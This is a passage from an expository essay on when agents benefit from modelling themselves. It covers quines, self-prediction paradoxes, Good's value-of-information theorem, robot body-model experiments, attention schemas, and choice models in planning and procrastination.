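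We could instead divide the organism in time. The mouse's choice today would be the regulator's response, and the tiredness left by yesterday's choices would be part of *S*. The theorem would then apply to how the mouse responds to its tiredness, but it still wouldn't imply that the mouse predicts tomorrow's choice.

Another way is to let one part of the agent regulate the rest. *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm* describes a regulator with a second model, of itself, and a second observer that supplies that model with information. This self-model is separate from the regulator's first model, so good regulation of the outside world doesn't guarantee that an agent has one.

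Even a sophisticated planner may need to know very little about itself. For example, a thermostat with a camera and a powerful computer could learn to predict the temperature from past temperatures, heater settings and pictures, and find that a room warms up soon after cocktail glasses appear. It could then compare possible heater settings and turn the heating down before the party. The thermostat needs to know how its heater affects the room, but it doesn't need a model of how it chooses between settings.

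Virgo and colleagues cover agents that regulate themselves, which they consider the usual case in biology. From their theorem they draw an informal corollary, which they call "perhaps surprising", that a good regulator of itself must have a model of its *environment*. For example, suppose a lizard keeps its body between 34°C and 36°C by moving between sun and shade, and its body warms only in the sun. If the lizard's internal state shows that it has been warming up, an observer can ascribe to it the belief that it is in the sun. This is a belief about the lizard's environment, even though its goal concerns its own body.

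This is nearly the opposite of the argument's conclusion. Even the ascribed model of the outside world may be as trivial as the doorstop's.

### Whether a complete self-model is possible

A common objection to self-models is that a complete one could never exist. The model would be part of the agent, so it would have to contain a model of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

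A map lying on the island it depicts has this problem. If the island is 10 km across and the scale is 1:1,000, the map is 10 metres across and contains a picture of itself one centimetre across. The third picture nested inside that one would be smaller than an atom.

The problem arises because a map has to draw everything to scale. A text can instead describe part of itself by giving a rule for producing that part. The following English instruction produces its own full text:

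> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Programmers call a program that prints its own code a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. This one is in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with `%r` marking the gap where the template itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with a copy of the template and prints the result. Because the program uses the same text as both the template and the filling, the template doesn't have to contain a copy of itself.

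The logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs can do much more with their own code than print it. Given any program that does something with a piece of code, such as count its lines, one can build a program that does the same with its own code. A finite agent can therefore contain a complete description of its own program and use it.

An agent that knows its program may still not know its physical state. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) proves, for a general model of physical interactions, that no component added to a system to observe or represent it can represent the whole system completely. It concludes that self-representation can at best be heuristic, and that systems can't in general test their self-models empirically.

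Quines are consistent with this. A quine prints its own code correctly because its author wrote it that way, and it never examines the computer it runs on. Similarly, a robot that carries its own blueprint still has to use its sensors to find out that it has lost a leg, and the sensors may be faulty too.

### Why an agent can't always predict its own choice

An agent with a complete description of its program may still be unable to predict what it will do. Suppose an agent has to turn left or right. It gives its own code to a predictor, which is any program that takes an agent's code and outputs "left" or "right". The agent then does the opposite of whatever the predictor outputs.

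The agent turns right if the predictor outputs "left", and left if it outputs "right". If the predictor never finishes, the agent keeps waiting and gets no prediction. So the predictor can't be right about this agent, however sophisticated it is. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that there is no general method for answering some questions about what programs will do.

An outsider could still predict the agent's behaviour by running the same predictor and reversing the output. The agent fails only because it acts on the prediction.

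Self-prediction is possible for agents that respond in other ways. Let *f*(*p*) be what the agent does after predicting *p*, so that a prediction is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. With two options, there are only four possible rules:

| What the agent does | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always turns left | "left" |
| Always turns right | "right" |
| Does what it predicted | "left" and "right" |
| Does the opposite | none |

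The third rule has a different problem. Either prediction would come true, so the agent can't use accuracy to decide between them.

Probabilistic predictions help with the fourth. If an agent that predicts a probability *p* of turning right then turns right with probability 1 − *p*, a prediction of 50% is correct. More generally, at least one correct prediction exists if the probability of turning right changes continuously with the prediction. A correct prediction may not be very useful, though, since "50%" doesn't help the agent prepare for either turn.

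The contrary agent is in effect playing matching pennies against itself. In this game, two players each place a coin heads up or tails up, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. Hibbard (2015) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that if two programs play repeatedly and neither chooses at random, a program with enough computing resources to learn an accurate model of its opponent will always win.

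Hibbard also ran experiments in which each program used a table to learn its opponent's behaviour. The tables grew when a program won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. A program that chose heads or tails at random with equal probability would have won half its games against any opponent.

### Approximate self-models

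Hibbard answers the worry about endless self-models by arguing that an agent with limited experience and resources will learn only an approximate model of itself, just as it learns only an approximate model of its environment. An approximate model can leave out the details of the model itself, so the agent does not need an endless series of self-models.

He also argues that these limits are what make a self-model necessary. He proves that an agent able to calculate the best policy exactly would never choose to change its policy, provided that it changes only for a strict improvement and that the environment affects it only through what it observes. If switching to another policy were better, the original would not have been the best.

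A real agent can't calculate that much. It might do better with more memory or a faster processor, but it has trouble working out how much better. To find out what it would decide with twice the computing power, it would have to do that computation with the power it has now, and its surroundings keep changing while it does. It has the same trouble judging how much it would lose if it were damaged.

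Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn a reliability model from its own record. The agent calculates how well things went after earlier points in its history, treats those results as further observations, and learns to predict them. If it has usually done better after gaining memory, it can expect more memory to help without simulating the thoughts it would then have.

Learning from a record works only for changes similar to ones the agent has experienced. An agent that has never lost a sensor has little basis for predicting how badly it would perform without one, and it can't learn from damage that destroys it. A designer would have to build in some caution about such damage, for the same reasons that animals evolved a fear of predators.

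### Why free information about oneself doesn't hurt

A 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good gives a much better argument for self-models than the good regulator theorem does. Good showed that free information never lowers the expected utility of a consistent agent that is deciding alone.

Suppose the agent chooses an action *a*, and its utility *u*(*a*, *s*) also depends on an unknown state *s*. Before choosing, it can observe a signal *x*. The proof is short:

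1. Let *a*\* be the best action without the signal. Its expected utility is E[*u*(*a*\*, *s*)].
2. After any particular signal, the agent can still choose *a*\*. The best action given that signal is therefore at least as good: max E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*] ≥ E[*u*(*a*\*, *s*) | *x*], where the maximum is over all actions *a*.
3. Average both sides over the possible signals, weighted by their probabilities. The left side becomes the expected utility of observing the signal and then choosing. The right side becomes E[*u*(*a*\*, *s*)], the expected utility of choosing without it.

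So the agent expects to do at least as well with the signal. It expects to do strictly better if, after some signal that might occur, another action would be better than *a*\*.

The proof works whether *s* is a fact about the world or about the agent. Suppose a mouse is lame one day in five and can't tell unless it tests its leg. On a trip to a patch of seeds, it has a one in 100 chance of meeting a weasel, which catches a healthy mouse 10% of the time and a lame one 60% of the time. If the mouse's life is worth a thousand meals, the expected loss from a trip is one meal when it is healthy and six when it is lame, which averages to two meals over all days.

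If the patch holds three meals, a mouse that doesn't test its leg should always go, for an average gain of one meal per day. A mouse that tests its leg should go only when it is sound, for an average gain of

0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6

meals. Knowing about its leg is therefore worth 0.6 meals per day. If the patch held seven meals, the mouse should go even when lame, and if it held half a meal, the mouse should stay at home even when sound. The information would be worth nothing in either case.

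Good's theorem supports "never harmful on average" more directly than "nearly always useful". A self-model's usefulness depends on how often the agent's condition varies enough to change its best choice. If no mouse ever went lame and they all ran at the same speed, evolution could build in a suitable foraging distance from the burrow, and a mouse would gain nothing by measuring its speed.

The theorem's conditions can also fail:

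- **Cost.** The information has to be free, or at least cheaper than the benefit. If testing its leg takes the mouse so long that it misses a meal, it shouldn't bother.
- **Consistency over time.** The second step assumes that after each signal the agent makes the choice it would have wanted beforehand. An agent whose preferences will shift may be better off not knowing something that it would misuse.
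- **Other agents.** The third step assumes that observing the signal doesn't change the probabilities of the states. They might change if others can tell what the agent knows and act differently because of it.

The theorem is also limited because "expected" refers to the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. A mouse may expect to benefit from checking its leg, but then mistake stiffness for lameness, stay at home and lose food. Good's agent would know how reliable its check was and would ignore a result too unreliable to act on.

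These conditions are easier to meet for some self-models than for others. Testing a leg doesn't make the mouse lame, and checking a record of past errors doesn't change the record. But an agent's prediction of its own choice can change that choice, as it does for the agent that always turns the opposite way from its prediction. Good's theorem is therefore a stronger argument for body models and reliability models than for choice models.

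### Whether robust agency requires a self

Some people argue that an agent needs a self to be robust, meaning able to keep pursuing its goals when its surroundings change or an opponent interferes. This position draws on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as systems that continually produce themselves. A bacterium keeps its internal ion concentration steady while the water around it changes, and a caterpillar remains the same individual as it becomes a butterfly. On this view, the self is the process that keeps the organism going and separate from its environment.

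But an organism can maintain itself without modelling itself. The bacterium can respond to each disturbance with a separate chemical feedback loop, and no loop has to contain a description of the whole cell. At most, the argument shows that robust agents need a self in Maturana and Varela's sense.

Another part of the argument is more relevant to self-models. An agent needs some way to decide what deserves thought. A built-in rule can sometimes do this instead of a reliability model, as with the mouse and the rustle. The agent also needs to keep opponents from predicting its behaviour. Knowing its own patterns could help, but it can also do this by choosing at random.

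AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players without having to maintain itself. Supporters of the argument can reply that Go is a narrow task with fixed rules, and that agents in less predictable surroundings need more than AlphaGo did. That is plausible, but it would mean that whether an agent needs a self depends on the task.

### Self-models as a by-product of prediction

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains self-models without assuming that they are useful for planning. In his view, the cortex learns to predict its inputs. Some of those inputs depend on what the brain is doing, so the learning process favors modeling the brain too.

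For example, the image on a mouse's retina shifts when the mouse turns its head. A brain that can predict the turn can predict the shift, so learning to predict the mouse's movements would be useful even if the mouse never made a plan. But a network that learns only to predict recordings from cameras it doesn't control wouldn't benefit from modeling itself in this way, because its activity doesn't affect the recordings.

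Byrnes applies this to people's intuitions about their own minds. He suggests that the ordinary idea of awareness is a model of how the cortex works, in particular of how it handles thoughts one at a time. The model can help the brain predict what it will do next even if it describes neurons poorly.

He adds that an incentive to learn a pattern doesn't guarantee that the brain will learn it. The incentive may also be weak in animals with simple brains and simple lives. And even if self-models begin as a by-product of prediction, evolution may have adjusted the brain to form better ones because they help with planning.

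Byrnes's account also makes Good's theorem easier to apply. If a brain has already learned about itself in order to predict its inputs, its planner can use that information with little extra work.

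## When modelling one's own body helps

We can't use Good's theorem to work out how much a self-model is worth to a particular agent. This is easier to measure in robots, because researchers can give the same experience to a robot that learns a body model and one that doesn't, then compare how well they do.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

An early example is Bongard's limping robot, which he built in 2006 with Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but it started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A search program then produced 15 candidate models, each with a different arrangement of limbs that might explain the readings. The robot looked for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, made that movement, and revised the candidates.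 After 16 movements, it used the best model to search for a way of walking, then tried it on the floor.

Choosing informative movements seemed to help. The robot found the right arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random. The difference was clearer after the robot lost part of a leg, when its estimate of the shortened leg was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random versions. Runs in which the candidate body models disagreed more also tended to have larger errors, so a robot could use the disagreement as a simple estimate of how reliable its body model is.

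The robot's task was a good deal easier because its simulator already contained the relevant physics, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out, and because after the damage the robot considered only changes in the size of its limbs, not new arrangements. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson compared its walking with random movement, not with a robot that had learned to walk directly by trial and error. Their experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn a usable body model from very few movements, but it doesn't measure the advantage over learning without one.

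### Practising inside the model

Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who include Lipson, did make that comparison. Their robots learned how they moved entirely from data, in these steps:

1. The robot moves its motors at random. It records its state, the command it gives and the state that follows. The state consists of the position and speed of each motor, the velocity of the body in three directions, and how far the body tilts.
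2. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and the command. This network is the body model.
3. A second network, the policy, receives one real starting state and chooses a command. The body model predicts the result, the policy chooses its next command from that prediction, and this continues until the imagined attempt ends.
4. A reward scores the attempt, for example by adding up the forward speed. A standard learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy to score higher.
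5. After many imagined attempts, the robot uses the policy for real.

Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, began to catch itself when falling after about 100,000 steps of imagined practice in its self-model. By 500,000 steps it used all four legs to land and take a first step, and near a million it could walk. Learning in the original simulator took about as long, so the self-model reduced how much the robot had to move but not how much it had to practise.

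Practice of this kind can go wrong because each prediction starts from the previous one. If an error grows by 5% at every step, it is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. The policy may also learn a movement that works only because the model is wrong.

The researchers measured the benefit on six simulated robots with different numbers of degrees of freedom, the independent ways a body can move. For each robot, they trained one policy directly on a set of data and another inside a body model learned from the same amount of data. With 1,000 data points, the percentage gain from the body model rose with the number of degrees of freedom, and a straight line through the six results accounted for 90% of the variation in the gain (R² = 0.90).

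They then tested a real four-legged robot with 12 joints, using 6,000 data points, and reported a 3,000% improvement over direct learning. They also changed a simulated robot's reward from forward to upward speed. The robot learned to jump inside its existing body model, without collecting new data.

### How much of the gain comes from modelling the self

Six bodies are too few to establish how the gain depends on complexity. A standard 95% confidence interval for an R² of 0.90 from six points runs from about 0.36 to 0.99. The robots also differ in ways other than their joints. A humanoid, for example, falls over more easily than a four-legged robot.

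The percentages are also hard to interpret because the direct learner sometimes failed almost completely. The real robot never walked without the body model. Suppose that switching from direct learning to a body model increases one robot's distance from 0.1 to 3.1 metres and another's from 1 to 4 metres. Both gain three metres, but the improvement is 3,000% for the first and 300% for the second. If direct learning fails more often on complicated bodies, the percentage gain will rise with complexity even if the gain in distance doesn't.

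The gap might also have been smaller if the body model had been compared with a better direct method than PPO. PPO uses each batch of experience briefly and then discards it, so it does badly with little data, while other direct methods store their data and reuse it. When the researchers instead used a controller that moved the real robot's legs in regular waves, the robot could make some progress without a body model. It still walked further and straighter with one, but the difference was smaller.

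The most important problem is that the "self-model" also models the robot's surroundings. The researchers left the foot-contact sensors out of its inputs, but it still had to predict how fast the body would move, which depends on how the ground pushes back. If the floor became icy, the model would be wrong even though the body hadn't changed. The experiment therefore largely compares learning with a model to learning without one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that complex organisms benefit from separating a model of the self from a model of everything else, but neither of their learners had separate models.

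To test whether a separate body model helps, researchers could give the same data to two robots, one that models everything with a single network and one that models its body and its surroundings with separate networks. They would then change only the floor, or only a leg, and measure how much new data each robot needed. With five conditions of the body and four kinds of floor, the first robot might have to learn 20 combinations, while the second might learn nine parts and combine them. Separate models would reduce the amount of learning less if the effects of body and floor depend on each other, as when a damaged foot's grip on ice depends on both the foot and the ice.

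Another test would be to have the robot operate a remote-controlled puppet with as many joints as its own body. If modelling the puppet helped as much as modelling its own body, the benefit would come from modelling something complicated that the robot controls, whether or not it is part of the robot.

### Robots that learn which body is theirs

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a humanoid that picks out its own body from several in view. It compares what it sees with what it senses of its own movement, and identifies the body that moves in response to its commands. It then builds a three-dimensional model of that body, which it uses to reach for things, plan around obstacles and imitate people. Earlier visual methods assumed that the robot already knew which body was its own. If its model treated every body in view alike, the robot couldn't tell which one its commands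 would move, so this is a better example of a benefit that depends on modelling the self.

Some of these models also don't represent the ground. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) defines a self-model as a general-purpose representation of a robot's physical shape and structure. Such a model can predict where a hand will be when the elbow bends, whatever the robot is standing on, but it can't predict by itself whether a foot will slip.

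*Know Your Body* (2026) goes further in separating the self from the world. In its system, a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, controls a robot using a partial body model. The system stores the body model separately from the robot's current state and from what it has learned about the effects of its actions. If the robot changes its grip on a tool, for example, it has to update how the tool is attached to its hand, but not its model of its fingers. If it later corrects an estimate of its body, it can reinterpret an old experience without changing the record of what happened. The experiment with two modelling robots would test this kind of separation.

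Learning a body model through random movement can be risky, especially for a robot that is already damaged. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a damaged legged robot that uses its usual gait instead. Motion sensors record how the robot moves, and a physics program simulates how it would move with various parts missing. By comparing the two, the robot can identify the damage without outside cameras. The method requires a good simulation of the healthy body, and the robot must still be able to attempt its usual gait.

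A body model built from camera images can also become unreliable when the robot can't see itself well, even if its body hasn't changed. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, added blur and other visual noise to the images that robots used to model themselves. The noise made the robots worse at predicting their shape, planning movements and recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from a cluttered background restored performance to nearly its original level.

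### Models of attention

An agent can also model its own processing. Attention, in people and machines, gives some information more influence than the rest. According to neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory, the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it, called an attention schema, much as it uses a model of the body to control the limbs.

*The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) tested the idea with a simple game. A ball falls through a 10-by-10 grid, and the agent tries to catch it with a paddle. Random noise covers the grid except in a 3-by-3 window that the agent can move. On each of ten steps, the agent gains half a point if the ball is in the window and loses half a point if it isn't. It also gains two points for a catch and loses two for a miss. The attention schema is a second grid that shows where the window is.

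Five agents trained with the schema averaged about 3.5 out of 5 points for tracking, which means they kept the ball in the window on about 8.5 steps out of ten. Their catching score of about 0.8 corresponds to catching 70% of the balls. Agents trained without the schema scored only about 0.4 for tracking, or 5.4 steps out of ten, and were also poor at catching.

This is a large difference, but the researchers supplied the schema, and it was always right. The window works much like a movable eye, so the schema is close to a ready-made body model. In principle, an agent could work out where the window is by looking for the patch without noise. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that a larger network, or one with more training, might learn to do this. Their result shows how much a small network benefits from being given the window's location.

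In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), Piefke, Doerig and colleagues tested whether an agent would develop a schema on its own. They replaced the ready-made schema with a black square that started at the window's position, and the agent had to move the square and the window separately. With half the grid's squares randomly black, the trained agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking and 1.73 out of 2 for catching, about as well as an agent with a ready-made schema. When the researchers made the square move at random, the scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03. The agent had learned to use the square as a hint about where its window was, although the square didn't follow the window exactly.

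The benefit depended on how much the agent could tell from the grid alone. At 50% noise, a separate network could locate the window from the visible grid 60% of the time, and the square raised this to 81%. The square made little difference to the score when there was no noise, or when noise turned everything except the window black, which made the window obvious. Good's theorem would lead us to expect this, but Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

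At full noise, the agent's square still carried information about the window, even though the agent hardly needed it. An agent can therefore learn something about itself without benefiting much from it.

### Agents that work together

An attention schema might also help agents to cooperate. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) cite Conant and Ashby as a reason to expect that a model of attention would help to control it. They compared five designs. In the one with an attention schema, the agent learned to predict its own attention and used the predictor to adjust it. Teams of agents had to avoid ghosts in one game and clean a maze in another. The design with the schema did best, but the researchers call the results preliminary and the advantage "marginal".

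Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for the source of such an advantage. They first trained networks to sort pictures, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some of the networks also learned to predict their own attention. The researchers then trained each network to judge whether a pattern of attention really came from another network or was a scrambled copy. Guessing would be right half the time. The average accuracy was:

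| | Judge has a schema | Judge has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Judged network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Judged network has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema mostly made a network easier for others to judge. Having a schema improved a network's judgement of another network by about ten percentage points if the other network had one too, and by only about two if the other didn't. Schemas made no significant difference to how well networks sorted pictures, so the benefit wasn't general.

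In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together and scored lower when they chose the same squares. Pairs with no schemas averaged 1.76 points and pairs with one averaged 1.91. Pairs with two averaged 2.04, about 16% more than pairs with none.

Unlike the others, the networks with a schema could also switch off parts of their attention. This made their attention sparser, which might have made the scrambled copies easier to spot. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need networks that can switch off parts of their attention but don't learn to predict it.

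### Networks that predict their own activity

Self-prediction might make a network more predictable by changing the network itself. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested this with networks that classified handwritten digits, small colour photographs or film reviews. The networks also had to predict their own activations, the numbers that their internal units produce. Training minimised

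*L* = *w*c × classification error + *w*s × average of (*â* − *a*)²

where *a* is an activation, *â* is the network's prediction of it, and the two weights set the importance of each task. The network can lower the last term by predicting better or by making *a* easier to predict. For example, if it halved every activation and every prediction, the squared error would fall to a quarter without any improvement in relative accuracy.

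The researchers trained each version of a network ten times and measured its complexity by the spread of the weights in its final layer and by its real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. Both measures were generally lower in networks that predicted themselves. Placing more emphasis on self-prediction usually lowered the threshold further. The researchers plot these reductions but don't state their size in numbers.

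The simpler networks' accuracy at their main task stayed about the same or fell slightly on digits and photographs, and rose slightly on film reviews. When the researchers gave self-prediction too much weight in the smallest digit networks, those networks largely failed to learn the digits. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that simpler networks should be easier for others to predict, which fits Farrell and colleagues' results. Premakumar and colleagues also write that a schema "greatly improves performance" in groups of agents, but they cite experiments that Liu and colleagues describe as showing a marginal advantage.

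These networks may not have had to learn much about themselves. In the digit networks, the final layer receives the activations it has to predict, so it could succeed by copying them. The experiments also don't compare self-prediction with any other additional task. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) shows mathematically how training on a second task can improve a network's performance on the first, depending on how closely the tasks are related and how noisy the data are. That explanation doesn't require the second task to be about the network.

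A useful comparison would be a network that predicts the activations of another, unchanging network. It would have just as much to predict but couldn't make its target simpler. If it still became as simple as a self-modelling network, the simplification would come from having an extra task, not from self-modelling.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a more active kind of self-model. The network makes controlled changes to its own structure, observes how they affect its performance, and learns to predict the effects of such changes. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's robot similarly chose movements that would reveal its shape. Experimenting this way gives the network evidence about what its parts do, which it couldn't get by copying its activations.

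### When a body model is worth learning

The robot experiments suggest that a body model is most useful to an agent with a complicated body and little experience of moving it. A simple body may need only a few commands, which the agent can learn by trying them or which evolution or a designer can build in. With plenty of experience, learning directly can do as well as using a body model. The evidence that a body model helps more when experience is scarce is stronger than the evidence that its benefit rises linearly with the number of joints.

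A body model is also more useful when the agent has several tasks to learn. Suppose a robot needs 6,000 real movements to learn a body model, after which it can practise any task inside the model. Learning a task directly takes 2,000 movements. Using the model therefore takes three times as many movements as direct learning for one task, the same number for three tasks, and 14,000 fewer for ten. Any reusable model can save effort in this way, but the agent uses its body in every task, while a particular floor or tool may be absent from the next one. That is a good reason to model the body separately, although no experiment has yet measured how large the benefit is.

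A body model saves even more training when the robot is damaged. If a leg breaks, a robot that learned ten tasks directly may have to relearn all ten, while a robot with a body model can correct the model once and use it to practise the tasks again. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling with methods that adjust the robot's behaviour directly. Those methods often assume that the damaged robot still moves much like the simulation of the healthy one, whereas self-modelling can cope with very large changes. The paper also calls self-modelling "sample intensive", so a robot with minor damage may do better to adjust its gait than to update its body model.

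## When predicting one's own choices helps or harms

A robot can use a body model to predict where it will end up if it turns left, but it needs a choice model to predict whether it will decide to turn left. An agent that plans more than one step ahead always assumes something about its later choices, because the value of its first step depends on what it does next.

### The assumption inside a plan

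Planning programs usually assume that the agent will choose as well as possible at every later step. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this:

*V*\*(*s*) = max over *a* of E[*r* + γ*V*\*(*s*′)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the value of being in situation *s*, *r* is the immediate reward for action *a*, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The "max" applies to the current choice and again inside *V*\*(*s*′), so the equation assumes the agent will make the best choice at every future step.

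If the agent will in fact follow some policy π, the value of its situation is instead

*V*π(*s*) = E[*r* + γ*V*π(*s*′)], where the action is π(*s*)

This has no "max". It counts whatever the agent will do, good or bad.

The two equations can lead to different first moves. Suppose a mouse can eat beside its burrow, which is worth three meals, or go to a richer patch further away, where it must choose at dusk whether to leave. Leaving makes the trip worth five meals, but staying for one more seed exposes the mouse to owls and reduces the trip's average value to one meal. The Bellman equation assumes that the mouse will leave, so it values the far patch at five meals, and the mouse should go there. But if the mouse has an urge to keep eating and always stays, the far patch is worth only one meal, and the mouse should eat beside its burrow.

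If the mouse leaves at dusk with probability *q*, the far patch is worth 1 + 4*q* meals, which is more than three only if *q* is above one half. A choice model is useful here if the mouse can use it to determine whether *q* is above or below one half.

If the mouse will plan again at dusk, with the same goals and enough time and information, it will make the best choice, and the Bellman equation will predict its behaviour correctly. The mouse gains from a separate model of its own choices only if something will make it depart from the plan, such as an instinct, a habit, a change in preferences or a mistake.

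An agent can benefit from taking into account even its own deliberate randomness. In an exercise from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, an agent has to walk past a cliff while choosing a random action one time in ten, in order to explore. An algorithm called Q-learning uses the maximum estimated value of the next actions, as if the agent will always choose the best one. It learns the shortest path, along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off. Another algorithm, SARSA, learns the value of what the agent actually does, including the random steps. It learns a longer path away from the edge and scores better during training.

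### Choice models that narrow a search

Many planning programs contain a choice model for a different reason. They have too many options to examine. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so there are nearly four billion ways to play the next four moves. A program that considers only five likely moves in each position has to examine 625 of these sequences.

DeepMind's 2017 programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used a neural network to give each move a probability, then searched mainly the probable moves before choosing one. Training adjusted the network to match the search's choices, so the network learned to predict what the whole program would play after searching. Better predictions improved the next search, which gave the network better choices to learn from. Because each program played against itself, the same network also predicted the opponent's moves.

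This network is a choice model by the definition used here, but it only has to suggest a few moves worth considering, and the search can reject the bad ones. The mouse at dusk, however, needs to know about a bad choice that it won't be able to reject.

Yoo, de la Torre and Yang (2023), in *Dual policy as self-model for planning*, tested a choice model that could do both jobs. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal in a box without being caught by a predator. It could move in any direction, so it couldn't consider every action. They compared three designs:

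- The simple agent had a policy network, which learned by trial and error which actions bring reward. It never planned.
- The shared-policy agent also had a learned world model. When it planned, its policy network suggested the actions to consider.
- The dual-policy agent took its suggestions from an additional network, which learned to predict the actions that the agent had really taken.

To plan, an agent sampled four possible first actions, simulated up to four steps after each, and compared the predicted rewards. Both planning agents switched at random between planned and unplanned actions. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which each agent reached the goal.

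| | Simple | Shared policy | Dual policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 65.8 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Map 10 units wide | 62.5 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Map 20 units wide | 27.5 | 56.4 | 87.4 |
| Map 30 units wide | 7.7 | 18.3 | 49.3 |
| With a flight reflex | about 97 | 97.8 | 92.6 |
| With a freeze reflex | 41.7 | 72.4 | 80.7 |

In the standard test, the additional network did not significantly change the success rate, but the results varied about half as much. It helped greatly on larger maps, which Yoo and colleagues attribute to better exploration. It may also have helped because the agent's past actions included planned ones, so the network could learn from the results of earlier planning, as AlphaZero's network did. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

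The reflexes test whether a choice model can help an agent plan around its own instincts. When the predator came too close, a built-in response took over and made the agent flee or freeze. Freezing was harmful because the predator could then catch the agent. A shared-policy agent would simulate dodging in situations where it would actually freeze. The dual-policy agent could learn from its past actions that it freezes when the predator is too close, and choose a route that stayed farther away. It died in 18.6% of episodes, compared with 22.8% for the shared-policy agent.

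With the useful flight reflex, however, the dual-policy agent died in 6.4% of episodes and the shared-policy agent in 2.0%. Yoo and colleagues had expected no benefit here, because the reflex and the learned policy would mostly agree, but they don't explain why the dual-policy agent did worse. Its additional network may have copied the agent's behaviour imperfectly, introducing errors where the policy network was already accurate. Yoo and colleagues used only one kind of environment, so the experiment is modest evidence that a choice model helps when an agent has a harmful instinct that its planner would otherwise ignore.

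Yoo and colleagues also found that smaller additional networks, which make planning faster, performed better. *Thinker* (2023) combines a world model and a choice model in one system that learns from real experience. It trains the two separately, so that errors in predicting the world don't damage the learned policy.

More recent results suggest limits to this use of choice models. In *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026), a fast learned policy proposes a whole path for a robot, and a slower planner takes over if the path hits something or misses the goal. Starting the slower planner from the rejected path gave no consistent benefit. A program can also plan far ahead without this kind of choice model. The planner in *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) used no suggestions from a learned policy and succeeded in 84.4% and 69.5% of trials at two long planning distances, compared with 75.9%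 and 61.4% for the best rivals that also used none.

### Knowing that one will be impatient

An agent may also depart from its plan because its preferences change as a reward or an unpleasant task gets closer. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, examined whether it helps to foresee this. Their agent gives full weight to the present and a smaller weight, β, to everything later:

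*U* = (utility now) + β × (sum of all later utilities)

The model also allows for ordinary discounting, but the examples leave it out. If β is one half, the agent halves all future values, whether they are a week or a year away. In week 1 it prefers a reward of 13 in week 4 to a reward of 8 in week 3, since it halves both. When week 3 comes, it prefers 8 immediately to 13 a week later, which it values at 6.5.

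O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two agents with the same preferences. The naive agent wrongly expects to be patient from next week on, while the sophisticated agent correctly predicts its own impatience.

In one example, an agent has a coupon for one film in the next four weeks, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in turn. A patient agent would wait for the last. The naive agent expects to wait too, so each week it compares the current film with half of 13, which is 6.5. It skips the films worth 3 and 5, then uses its coupon in week 3 on the film worth 8.

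The sophisticated agent reasons backwards:

1. In week 3 it would take 8 immediately instead of waiting for 13, which would then count as 6.5.
2. In week 2, waiting would therefore lead to the film worth 8, which would count as 4. It would take 5 immediately.
3. In week 1, waiting would therefore lead to the film worth 5, which counts as 2.5. It takes 3 immediately.

The agent that accurately predicts its own choices ends up with the worst of the four films. Even in week 1, it would have preferred the naive agent's outcome, a week 3 film worth 8, which it counts as 4 at that point. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem assumes that the agent's later choices will match its current preferences.

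In another example, the agent has to write a report in one of the four weeks and misses that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, so a patient agent would write the report in week 1. The naive agent compares losing 3 now with half of 5 next week, and puts the report off. In week 2 it compares 5 with half of 8, and in week 3 it compares 8 with half of 13. It delays each time, so it writes the report in week 4 and misses the best film.

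The sophisticated agent again starts from the end:

1. In week 3 it would put the report off, because 8 is more than 6.5.
2. In week 2, waiting would therefore mean writing the report in week 4, which would count as 6.5. It would write it immediately, at a cost of 5.
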